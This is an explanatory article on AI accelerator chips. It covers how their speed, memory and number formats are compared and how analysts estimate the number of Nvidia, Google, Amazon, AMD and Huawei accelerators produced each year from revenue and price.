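# How many AI accelerators exist and are made each year, and whether the installed stock by itself bears on AI risk

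## What is an AI accelerator, and what exactly is being counted?

An AI accelerator is a computer chip designed for the enormous volume of simple arithmetic behind modern AI models. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres to train new models and run finished ones for users. Nvidia sells the best-known line, whose recent generations are called Hopper and Blackwell. Google designs its own, the TPU (Tensor Processing Unit), and so does Amazon, with the Trainium. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all AI accelerators. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. That number is an estimate, because the designers rarely publish their sales. It also needs careful wording, because people use "chip"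 and "GPU" for several different things.

### The arithmetic and the chips that do it

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of numbers called weights or parameters, arranged in large tables (matrices). To produce any output, the computer multiplies its input by one table after another. If a table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, its input is 1,000 numbers, and each row produces one number of output. For each row, the computer multiplies every input number by the matching weight and adds up the products. The whole table takes a million multiplications and nearly a million additions. No row's result depends on another's, so a chip with enough arithmetic units could work on all the rows at once.

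An ordinary processor, or CPU, has a modest number of complex cores. Each core runs a program's instructions in order, and the CPU does well when every step depends on the one before. Vera, the CPU that Nvidia pairs with Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, has 88 cores (TrendForce, 2025). An accelerator uses its silicon for thousands of much simpler units that perform the same operation on different numbers.

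Gaming chips are more similar to AI accelerators. Nvidia's accelerators developed from the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip originally made for drawing video-game images, which also requires many calculations at once. The two now differ mainly in their memory and how they connect to other chips. Codesota's *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026) lists 32 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a catalogue from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 180 gigabytes for the B200, a standard Blackwell accelerator. The gaming card plugs into a slot in a PC, while the accelerator usually goes into a rack where fast links join it to many others.

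### Operations, number formats and memory

Computing work is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The table above takes about 2 million FLOP, two for each weight. People say "flops" for both FLOP, which is an amount of work, and FLOP per second, which is a speed, like kilometres per hour. In Rev's March 2025 transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang presents a rack of "one exaflops", meaning a speed of a million trillion operations per second. At that speed, the rack would perform 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in an hour.

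A chip's speed means little without its number format, which is how many bits (binary digits) the chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. A weight of 0.7312 keeps about three decimal digits in a common 16-bit format, while at 4 bits it is rounded to the nearest of 16 permitted values. Models tolerate this rounding better than one might expect. Numbers with fewer bits are also easier to multiply, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second. The same chip therefore has a different speed for each format. The H100, the main Hopper chip, peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit ones. AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to gain more speed this way.

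These are all peak figures, which a chip can reach only if data arrives fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that TSMC mounts beside the processor to give data a short, wide path. HBM is the most expensive component of an accelerator, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it.

An example shows why buyers pay so much for it. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model from memory again for every token, as Huang explains in Rev's transcript. A model with 70 billion 8-bit (one-byte) weights takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. That memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second on SemiAnalysis' listing, so one pass through the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, and a single user gets at most 48 tokens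 per second. At two operations per weight, each token requires 140 billion FLOP. At peak speed the chip would finish that in 0.07 milliseconds and be idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this problem by batching, or serving many users with each pass through the weights, and some models need only a fraction of their weights for any given token. Even so, Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a bottleneck in memory bandwidth can severely limit a chip whose advertised FLOP per second look excellent.

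Larger models don't fit on one chip. Huang's example in the keynote was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with about 680 billion weights. At 8 bits each, the weights take up about 680 gigabytes, which nearly fills the memory of four B200s. Each chip computes its share and repeatedly passes partial results to the others, so the links between chips must be fast. Nvidia's NVLink connects the 72 Blackwell chips in a rack closely enough that software can treat them as one giant GPU. Slower networks connect the racks.

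Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights. The computer gives the model a piece of text such as "Paris is the capital of", compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly towards the right answer, and repeats this over a vast body of text. Inference uses the finished model to produce output, with the weights fixed. The amount of computation inference needs depends heavily on the length of the output. In one keynote demonstration, two models were asked to seat wedding guests around a table without upsetting the family. A conventional model gave a wrong answer in 439 tokens. R1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, gave a correct one in more than 8,000. Many accelerators can do both jobs, though Google has built some TPU versions mainly for one. Epoch AI describes the v5e as an inference chip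 and the v5p as a training chip.

### Dies and packages

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at a time, which limits the size of a die, and Nvidia has reached that limit. For Blackwell, it therefore places two dies side by side, with their memory, in one housing called a package. The B300, a later Blackwell version, has two dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. Buyers purchase the package as a single component at one price.

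In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Sun (2025), in *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, passed the figure on as it stood, and a reader would naturally picture 6 million of those components. There were 3 million. Epoch AI points to small print on Nvidia's own slide, which gives two GPUs per chip: Huang was counting dies. (The figure also excluded China.)

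In March 2025, Nvidia began counting each processor die as a GPU. Huang told his audience that "Blackwell is really two GPUs in one Blackwell chip" and that it had been wrong to call the whole package a GPU. The choice of unit greatly affects growth rates. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports Huang saying at the same event that the four largest cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had already bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, in the first months of 2025. Because a Hopper package has one processor die, purchases rose by 38% in packages but nearly tripled in dies. Both figures are correct, but the 38% is the increase in the number of components the customers had to install.

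Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, it announced the Rubin rack as the NVL144, after its 144 dies, and then renamed it the NVL72, after its 72 packages. Nvidia's figures can't all be converted to packages by halving them, because Huang's plan for Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, puts four dies in a package. Packages are the steadier unit, and Epoch AI counts in them. From here on, one chip means one package.

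### Chips, computing power and time

Even a correct count of packages doesn't measure their computing power. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about two-thirds as many operations per second as an H100, and Google's TPUv7 about 2.3 times as many. Analysts therefore often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its rated peak speed. The two measures can change at quite different rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom raised its TPU shipments by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

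Headlines easily drop the word "equivalent". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put world capacity at more than 15 million H100s in January 2026, a figure that measures computing power but reads like a count of chips. The two are especially easy to confuse for the end of 2025, when Epoch's estimates come to about 20 million chips and about 20 million H100-equivalents. The totals match because weaker and older chips roughly offset the stronger Blackwells, and there is no reason to expect this to last as newer chips take over.

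The number of accelerators made in a year also differs from the number in existence. For most durable machines, a year's output is a small part of the existing stock, but more than half of those 20 million H100-equivalents were new in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these figures, adds up deliveries without subtracting chips that owners have since scrapped. This overstates the total, but probably only slightly, because the chips old enough to retire are few and slow compared with recent ones.

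The database also counts chips once they are ready to install, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Chips need a building, electricity, cooling and a network before they can do anything. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, reports that Microsoft had its first racks of GB200s, a Blackwell product, running in October 2024, and that OpenAI released the first model trained even partly on such racks no earlier than December 2025. Lockwood infers that new chips take about a year to start earning revenue. That seems too strong, since training and testing a model take months and the same chips could have served users of older models in the meantime. Still, there is clearly a delay between delivery and useful work, and companies' wording can leave it unclear which they mean. When Amazon reported in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", Epoch AI had to consider whether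 that meant delivered or operating.

### What the counts leave out

The usual counts cover data-centre accelerators from the largest designers. They omit gaming GPUs, professional graphics cards, chips for self-driving cars, and the processors in phones and laptops, some of which can run small AI models. The omitted chips are very numerous. In *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), a transcript of his Washington speech, Huang refers to "hundreds of millions of GPUs" that can run Nvidia's software.

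Epoch AI defends excluding gaming cards partly on the grounds that close to 90% of Nvidia's revenue in recent years came from data centres. But revenue understates gaming cards' share of the world's raw computing power, because an RTX 5090 does about a fifth of an H100's 16-bit arithmetic for much less than a fifth of the price. The better reason, as in the R1 example, is that cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, scattered across millions of homes and connected only by the internet, are a poor substitute for a rack of linked accelerators when the model is large.

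Smaller makers of true accelerators are missing too. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them probably early versions far weaker than an H100. Microsoft makes Maia, Intel makes Gaudi, and the specialist firms Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova sell their own chips. Epoch guesses that all the omitted makers' chips together account for under 10% of the world's AI computing power. It acknowledges that this guess rests partly on tacit knowledge that a company operating at AMD's scale would have drawn more attention. The guess is probably good enough for estimating computing power, but a count of units could be further off, since a weak chip adds as much to it as a strong one.

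These chips do nothing without software, and existing software has to be rewritten for them. Huang says in *NVIDIA at GTC October* that an ordinary CPU program moved unchanged onto a GPU runs slower than before. If what a chip does depends entirely on the program it runs, then besides asking how many accelerators there are, we also have to ask what we can learn about risk from that number alone.

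## How much can one accelerator do, and how are different chips compared?

An H100 is rated at about 2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, the B200 at 4.5 quadrillion, and Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip, at 17.5 quadrillion. These three figures can be compared with one another, but published chip speeds often can't be. Nvidia publishes several speeds for Rubin in the number formats that AI uses, and the highest is more than twelve times the lowest.

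The table gives like-for-like peak speeds for Nvidia's main chips since 2022, in trillions of operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit peak | 16-bit peak | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1,979 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
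| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 180 | 8 | 1,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 288 | 7.75 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17,500 | 4,000 | 288 | 22 | about 2,500 for the whole site |

The H100 row comes from Nvidia's page for the chip. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for eight-chip servers, which have to be divided by eight. For example, Nvidia (2026) lists 1,440 gigabytes of memory and 64 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a B200 server. The H200's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis, and the power figures for the B200 and B300 come from a vendor's article, Introl's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra and B300*.

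Some of these values differ between sources or between versions of a chip. SemiAnalysis lists the B300 with 288 gigabytes of memory, but Nvidia gives 2.1 terabytes for a server of eight, or about 262 gigabytes each. Nvidia gives Rubin's bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second on its page for eight-chip servers and 19.2 on its page for the 72-chip rack. It also rates the rack versions of Blackwell, the GB200 and GB300, about 11% higher in 8-bit speed than the versions in the table. Differences of this size hardly affect an estimate of the world's computing power, but they make its third digit meaningless.

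Rubin's power figure, unlike the others, includes cooling, networking and CPUs. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per chip. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the comparable figure for an H100 would be about 1,400 watts.

### Reading a specification page

Nvidia's H100 page lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, twice the number in the table, because it assumes sparsity. If at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. Most models don't have zeros arranged this way, so the useful rating is the dense one, which assumes no skipping. Nvidia's H100 data sheet mentions the sparsity assumption in a footnote, which is easy to leave out when copying the figures. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a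 set of study notes, lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is the sparse rating. The dense rating is 990 trillion. Confusingly, 1,979 trillion is also the correct dense rating for 8-bit operations.

Differences in number format also make chips hard to compare. Nvidia projects that a server with eight Rubins will produce up to ten times as much text as one with eight B200s. According to the small print, the Rubin server uses sparse 4-bit arithmetic and the B200 server uses dense 4-bit arithmetic. Rubin's sparse 4-bit rating is 5.6 times the B200's dense rating, but its dense rating is only 3.9 times as high. The rest of the tenfold gain would have to come from memory, links, software and the choice of test.

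The speed of a 100-megawatt Rubin site depends on the arithmetic format. Nvidia lists 2,000 exaflops in sparse 4-bit, 1,400 in dense 4-bit, 700 in dense 8-bit and 160 in dense 16-bit. A speed quoted without its format is therefore of very little use.

Even "8-bit" is ambiguous, because a chip can treat eight bits as a whole number or as a floating-point number. The H100 handles both formats at the same speed, as does the B200. Nvidia has since cut back the whole-number circuits, so Rubin performs 250 trillion whole-number operations per second but 17,500 trillion floating-point ones. Someone who compared the chips by their whole-number speeds would wrongly conclude that Rubin is an eighth as fast as an H100.

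### Converting to H100-equivalents

To convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), Epoch AI divides each chip's peak dense 8-bit performance by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPU v7s, at about 2.3 H100e each, count as about 2.3 million H100e. A company with 200,000 chips, half of them B200s and half Trainium2s, has about 227,000 plus 67,000, or 294,000 H100e.

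Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that companies now use them widely for inference and that the major AI labs also train with them. It adds that another format would usually give the same answer, as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. This is true of the H100 and the B200 but not of Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed.

The number of H100s that one Rubin replaces therefore depends on the yardstick:

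- by 8-bit operations, 8.8
- by memory bandwidth, 6.6 (or 5.7 with Nvidia's lower figure)
- by 16-bit operations, 4.0
- by memory size, 3.6

A developer that replaced a million H100s with a million Rubins would own 8.8 million H100e, but if it still trained in 16-bit numbers, the new chips could do the work of only about 4 million H100s. As Rubins replace older chips, totals in H100e will increasingly overstate the growth in 16-bit capacity.

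The H200 shows the opposite error. It performs exactly as many operations per second as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, although its memory is 76% larger and 43% faster. Reading the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section takes 21 milliseconds on an H100 and under 15 on an H200, which raises one user's maximum speed from 48 tokens per second to 69. Once the 70 gigabytes of weights are loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes free for its users' conversations and the H200 has 71.

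### Why writing text depends on memory

Engineers describe this trade-off with the roofline relation. A chip can't work faster than its arithmetic units allow, nor faster than data reaches them, so the lower of the two limits applies:

attainable speed = min(peak operations per second, bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a chip does with each byte it fetches from memory. When a model with 8-bit weights generates text for one user, the chip does two operations per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so it can then perform at most 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its 8-bit peak, and faster arithmetic units wouldn't raise that limit.

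Batching raises this limit by increasing the number of operations per byte. With 50 users, there are 100 operations per byte and the limit is 335 trillion operations per second. The H100 reaches its peak at 591 operations per byte, which takes about 295 users. By the same calculation, the H200 needs 206 users, because its memory is faster relative to its arithmetic, and Rubin needs about 400. If the study notes' sparse 16-bit rating were right, their estimate of the crossover for a 16-bit model would also double, from about 295 users to 591.

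In practice, each conversation also takes up memory on the chip. For every token already in a conversation, the model stores intermediate results that it will need again, called the key-value cache. In a common design with 70 billion weights, this takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits. If 295 users shared the H100's 10 free gigabytes, each would get 34 megabytes, enough for only about 200 tokens. At 262,000 tokens, one user's cache would take up 43 gigabytes, more than half the size of the model itself, and the chip would have to read it for every new token. Each user needs a separate cache, so serving more users at once doesn't reduce this reading per user, as it does for the weights.

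Model design and software can shift these limits. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that one server with eight B200s runs GLM-5, a model with 744 billion 8-bit weights, at up to 500 tokens per second for one user. At that speed each token takes 2 milliseconds, and in that time the server can read at most 128 gigabytes from the chips' memory, about a sixth of the model. Such speeds are possible because models like GLM-5 use only some of their weights for each token, and because some methods produce several tokens in one pass.

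When a model is being trained or is reading a user's prompt, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and do a lot of arithmetic with each weight it fetches. Peak operations per second and the H100e are therefore reasonable guides to a chip's performance on these jobs, though they can be poor guides to how fast it generates text.

This is why operators sometimes split the work between groups of chips. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a system in which one group of Nvidia chips processes prompts and another generates the answers. The split makes better use of both groups without changing any chip's rated speed or bandwidth. The essay concludes that the same accelerators can provide quite different amounts of computing capacity depending on how their owner arranges them.

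### Measuring inference instead

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index that compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as by their arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once in agentic work, where a model carries out a long task in many steps. Each request in the test has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to a Russian trade-press report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

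On this index, one GB300 is worth eight H200s. By 8-bit operations it is worth only about 2.5, so H100e leaves out most of the improvement. H100e overstates the next improvement, from the GB300 to Rubin, which multiplies 8-bit speed by 3.5 but the index by only about 2.2.

The choice of measure also changes how fast the whole stock appears to have grown. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times. The Russian report gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the latter. But that range covers uncertainty about which chips were sold, not about the index, which models what hardware could do and ignores how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted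 output. The growth estimate still holds if older chips also fall short by half, but 4.6 is too high if their software is more mature and they come closer to the prediction.

Direct measurements avoid that problem, but how many older chips a new one is worth depends on what the buyer is short of. SemiAnalysis runs the same models on different chips and records the output. In one of its comparisons, on a Kimi model with a trillion weights, Nvidia's B300 produced about 3,080 tokens per second and AMD's MI300X, a chip from 2023, produced about 320. That makes one B300 worth 9.7 MI300Xs. The ratio falls to 7.1 per megawatt and 4.1 per dollar of total cost, so a company with a fixed electricity supply would be right to use a different ratio from one with a fixed budget.

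Software differences also complicate these comparisons. Nvidia's H100 page cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks from April 2026 in which a B200 produces a million tokens for $0.02 and an H100 for $0.09. But the B200 ran Nvidia's own inference software, while the H100 ran vLLM. The B200 also served each user more slowly, at 55 tokens per second against 66, which leaves room for more users at once. So the 4.5-fold difference in cost doesn't come from the chips alone. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's article, collects cases in which chips with the same rated operations per second differed in measured output. More bandwidth alone accounted for a factor of 1.9, and better software for as much as 19.

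### How much of the peak training runs achieve

In training, utilisation usually means the number of operations the model's mathematics requires, divided by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. Memory bandwidth is less of an obstacle here, but chips lose time waiting for partial results from one another and repeating some calculations to avoid storing the results. When one chip among thousands fails, the others often have to stop and resume from a saved copy of the model.

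Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for the largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024. Companies rarely publish this figure for their newest models, so 40% is only a rough guide to current practice. At 40%, an H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP in a year of continuous use.

This percentage can't be applied directly to H100-equivalents, because Meta's figure is a share of the 16-bit peak, whereas H100e uses the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Measured against the 8-bit peak, Meta's run achieved about 20%. Multiplying a stock in H100e by 1,979 trillion and then by 40% would therefore overstate what the chips could do in a 16-bit run by a factor of two. Training in 8-bit numbers recovers some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time chips spend waiting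 for one another.

### How fast chips improve

Epoch AI estimates that raw performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. Other estimates vary with the chips and number formats included. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch estimate of 36% a year for 16-bit speed across AI accelerators in general. It also cites Del Sozzo and colleagues, who found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips alone doubled every 1.43 years, or grew by about 62% a year. In the table at the start of this section, 8-bit speed grew by 72% a year from the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed by 42% and memory size by 38%.

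Buyers care more about performance per dollar. In August 2026, Epoch AI found that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips had grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total performance of all the chips sold by what buyers paid for them, in 2025 dollars. It measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. The chip prices also help analysts estimate sales volumes.

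Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, including about $32 billion on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s. The GB300 gave 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price, and the GB200 gave 1.76 times. The average across all chips bought that quarter was 2.3 times the same H100 baseline, up from 0.92 times in the first quarter of 2023. An exponential curve fitted to all twelve quarters rises by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

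Performance per dollar has grown much less smoothly than the curve. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers mostly bought H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as they switched to Blackwell. The data include so few changes of chip generation that the rate for the next three years could easily be different.

Part of the 49% comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Epoch says that a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, allowing for inflation, or roughly $42,000. At that price, its performance per dollar implies about 60 quadrillion bit-operations per second. That matches the 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations that Introl lists for the chip, since 15 times 4 is 60. Its 8-bit rating of 5 quadrillion would give only 40 quadrillion. If Epoch's table used the 8-bit rating, the GB300 would be worse value than the GB200, and the same fit would give about 40% a year,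 which is still within Epoch's interval. 4-bit arithmetic is a real benefit to anyone whose model tolerates it, but developers can't keep halving the number of bits.

Price comparisons also need care, because Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners close to cost for their chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. By Epoch's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 and Amazon's Trainium2 offers 4.4 times, both far ahead of any Nvidia chip. The advantage would be much smaller for an outside buyer.

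Energy efficiency has improved more slowly. In its overview of AI chips, Epoch AI reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year and double their efficiency every 2.7 years. These figures conflict, because doubling every 2.7 years means growth of only 29% a year. The slower rate fits the other evidence better. Epoch's example of a threefold gain from the A100 of 2020 to the B200 of 2024 works out to 32% a year, and Heffernan cites a 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues that found 34%.

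Not every new chip improves on this measure. The B300 uses 40% more power than the B200 for the same 8-bit speed. The extra power supports faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory.

Owners keep using older chips after better ones appear. For leading Nvidia chips from the V100 onwards, Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. After that, the chip can still run models for users as long as the output is worth more than the electricity.

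## How many accelerators are made each year, and how is that known?

The largest designers delivered nearly 10 million AI accelerators in 2025, up from about 8 million in 2024. The combined computing power of the chips delivered each year grew much faster, from about 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to between 13 and 14 million. At the recent growth rate, the projected total for 2026 is between 30 and 35 million H100e.

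Analysts estimate most of these numbers from the chip companies' quarterly revenue, then check the results against other public information. The estimates have failed some of those checks, once by almost a factor of two.

### Production from 2022 to 2026

The table's counts through 2025 are annual sums of quarterly estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026, except for Amazon's, which follow a later correction. The 2026 rows cover only half a year and two makers. All figures are in millions.

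| Year | Maker | Chips | H100e | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia | 0.77 (0.59–0.99) | 0.27 (0.21–0.34) | from 31 January |
| 2022 | Google | 0.10 (0.07–0.14) | 0.01 (0.01–0.02) | November and December |
| 2023 | Nvidia | 1.29 (1.06–1.57) | 1.10 (0.91–1.32) | full year |
| 2023 | Google | 1.02 (0.71–1.39) | 0.19 (0.13–0.26) | full year |
| 2024 | Nvidia | 3.84 (3.19–4.62) | 3.32 (2.82–3.92) | full year |
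| 2024 | Google | 2.19 (1.44–3.10) | 0.73 (0.47–1.04) | full year |
| 2024 | Amazon | 0.5–1.3 | 0.24–0.39 | full year, rough |
| 2024 | AMD | 0.48 (0.36–0.63) | 0.55 (0.42–0.70) | full year |
| 2024 | Huawei | 0.45 (0.38–0.60) | 0.18 (0.13–0.24) | full year |
| 2025 | Nvidia | 4.5 (3.8–5.3) | 8.9 (7.6–10.5) | full year, last quarter from spending |
| 2025 | Google | 2.35 (1.72–3.06) | 2.17 (1.58–2.81) | to 2 November |
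| 2025 | Amazon | 1.1 | 0.74 | Trainium2 only |
| 2025 | AMD | 0.31 (0.20–0.46) | 0.47 (0.31–0.68) | to September |
| 2025 | Huawei | 0.80 (0.65–0.97) | 0.53 (0.45–0.62) | full year |
| 2026 | Nvidia | 3.5 (2.9–4.3) | 10.6 (8.7–12.9) | May to October, worked example below |
| 2026 | Google | 1.3 | 3.0 | April to September |

For most chips and quarters, Epoch AI gives a range that it thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true number. Most of the brackets in the table come from adding up the low ends and the high ends of those ranges separately. If the errors were independent, some would cancel and the brackets would be too wide. But a wrong price would push every quarter's estimate in the same direction, so the excess width may be small.

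The January estimates for Nvidia stop at 26 October 2025, but Epoch AI's later spending figures cover all of the fourth quarter. At about $37,000 for a GB200 and $43,000 for a GB300, that spending implies that buyers received nearly 1.2 million of the two chips in the quarter, which brings Nvidia's 2025 total to 4.5 million. Estimates of third-quarter spending on GB200s, GB300s and Google's TPU v6e had changed by less than 3% since January. Epoch AI updated the sales database again on 24 November 2026, so its current values may differ slightly from the table.

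Nvidia delivered about 16% more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but their combined computing power was 2.7 times as high. Most of this difference is due to Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI counts as 2.5 H100e each, based on the faster rack version. Nvidia also sold far fewer H20s, the weakened chips it had designed for China under American export rules, which count as 0.15 H100e each.

Estimates of industry-wide growth depend heavily on the starting year. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted a curve to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer analysis separates out the boom that followed ChatGPT, and puts growth at roughly 6 times in 2023 and about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the lower rate, new capacity doubles every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant, and buyers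 may have been between chip generations. The lower rate is the better guide to 2026, and multiplying 2025's total by 2.5 gives 33 to 35 million H100e for that year.

The table overstates growth between 2023 and 2024 because its estimates for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024. The combined total for Nvidia and Google grew by a factor of 3.1 over that period.

### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

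Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-centre division every quarter. Epoch AI converts that revenue into chips in a few steps, which amount to this formula:

chips of one type = data-centre revenue × computing share × hardware share × that chip's share ÷ price

The computing share excludes networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. The hardware share excludes software and cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates at 1% to 5% of computing revenue. Nvidia has told investors roughly how the remaining revenue divides between chip types. For example, it said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in one quarter of 2025.

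The price is harder to determine because Nvidia publishes no price list and large customers negotiate. Many Blackwells are also sold in complete racks, whose price includes cables, switches and CPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC estimated $36,000. After subtracting networking, Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300.

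For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110% in a year. Turning this into chips takes five assumptions:

- Networking made up 18% of the revenue, as it did in one quarter of 2025. That leaves $88.2 billion for computing.
- Software and cloud services made up 3% of computing, which leaves $85.6 billion for hardware.
- Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of the original $107.6 billion, with the same shares for networking and software. Rubin hardware then accounts for $15.9 billion and Blackwell for $69.7 billion.
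- Every Blackwell was a GB300 and cost $43,000, so customers received 1.62 million of them.
- A Rubin cost $60,000, about 40% more than a GB300, so customers received 265,000.

The total is about 1.9 million chips in three months. The estimate ranges from 1.6 to 2.3 million if hardware's share of data-centre revenue is between 76% and 84%, the GB300's price is within Epoch's range, and a Rubin costs between $50,000 and $75,000.

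The Blackwells' computing power comes to 4.1 million H100e and the Rubins' to 2.3 million. Rubin is only 14% of the chips but 36% of the computing power, so an error in its assumed price affects the H100e total much more than the chip count. If a Rubin sold for $50,000, the Rubins would add 2.8 million H100e, and at $75,000 they would add 1.9 million. Networking's assumed share of sales is also uncertain, since Nvidia has said that its networking sales are growing rapidly as buyers move to large racks. If that share had risen to 25%, the chip count would fall by almost 9%.

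Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia delivered about 1.05 million chips, or 2.5 million H100e, in the same quarter of 2025. So the number of chips grew by about 80% in a year, and their total computing power grew by a factor of 2.5, in line with the industry trend.

The table also includes the previous quarter, for which Nvidia reports total revenue of $96.2 billion. If 93% of that came from data centres, as in the following quarter, the same calculation gives 1.65 million chips. It includes no Rubin chips, because Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by July.

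### Checking the Nvidia method

Huang's October 2025 sales figures allow a direct test of Epoch AI's model. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion, along with Blackwells equivalent to 3 million packages, both excluding China. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period.

The two totals almost agree, at 6.84 million and 7 million. The Blackwell estimate, however, is 15% below Huang's figure. Even the upper ends of all the quarterly ranges add up to only 2.97 million, just short of his figure. A 90% interval should sometimes miss, but Blackwell is the best-documented product in the database.

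Part of the gap could come from assigning too much revenue to Hopper. Removing the 300,000 surplus Hoppers would free about $8 billion, enough for another 200,000 Blackwells. More than 200,000 Blackwells would still be unaccounted for, so the model's Blackwell price is probably too high as well. Dividing the roughly $100 billion of revenue that the model assigns to Blackwell by 3 million chips gives $33,000 each instead of $39,000.

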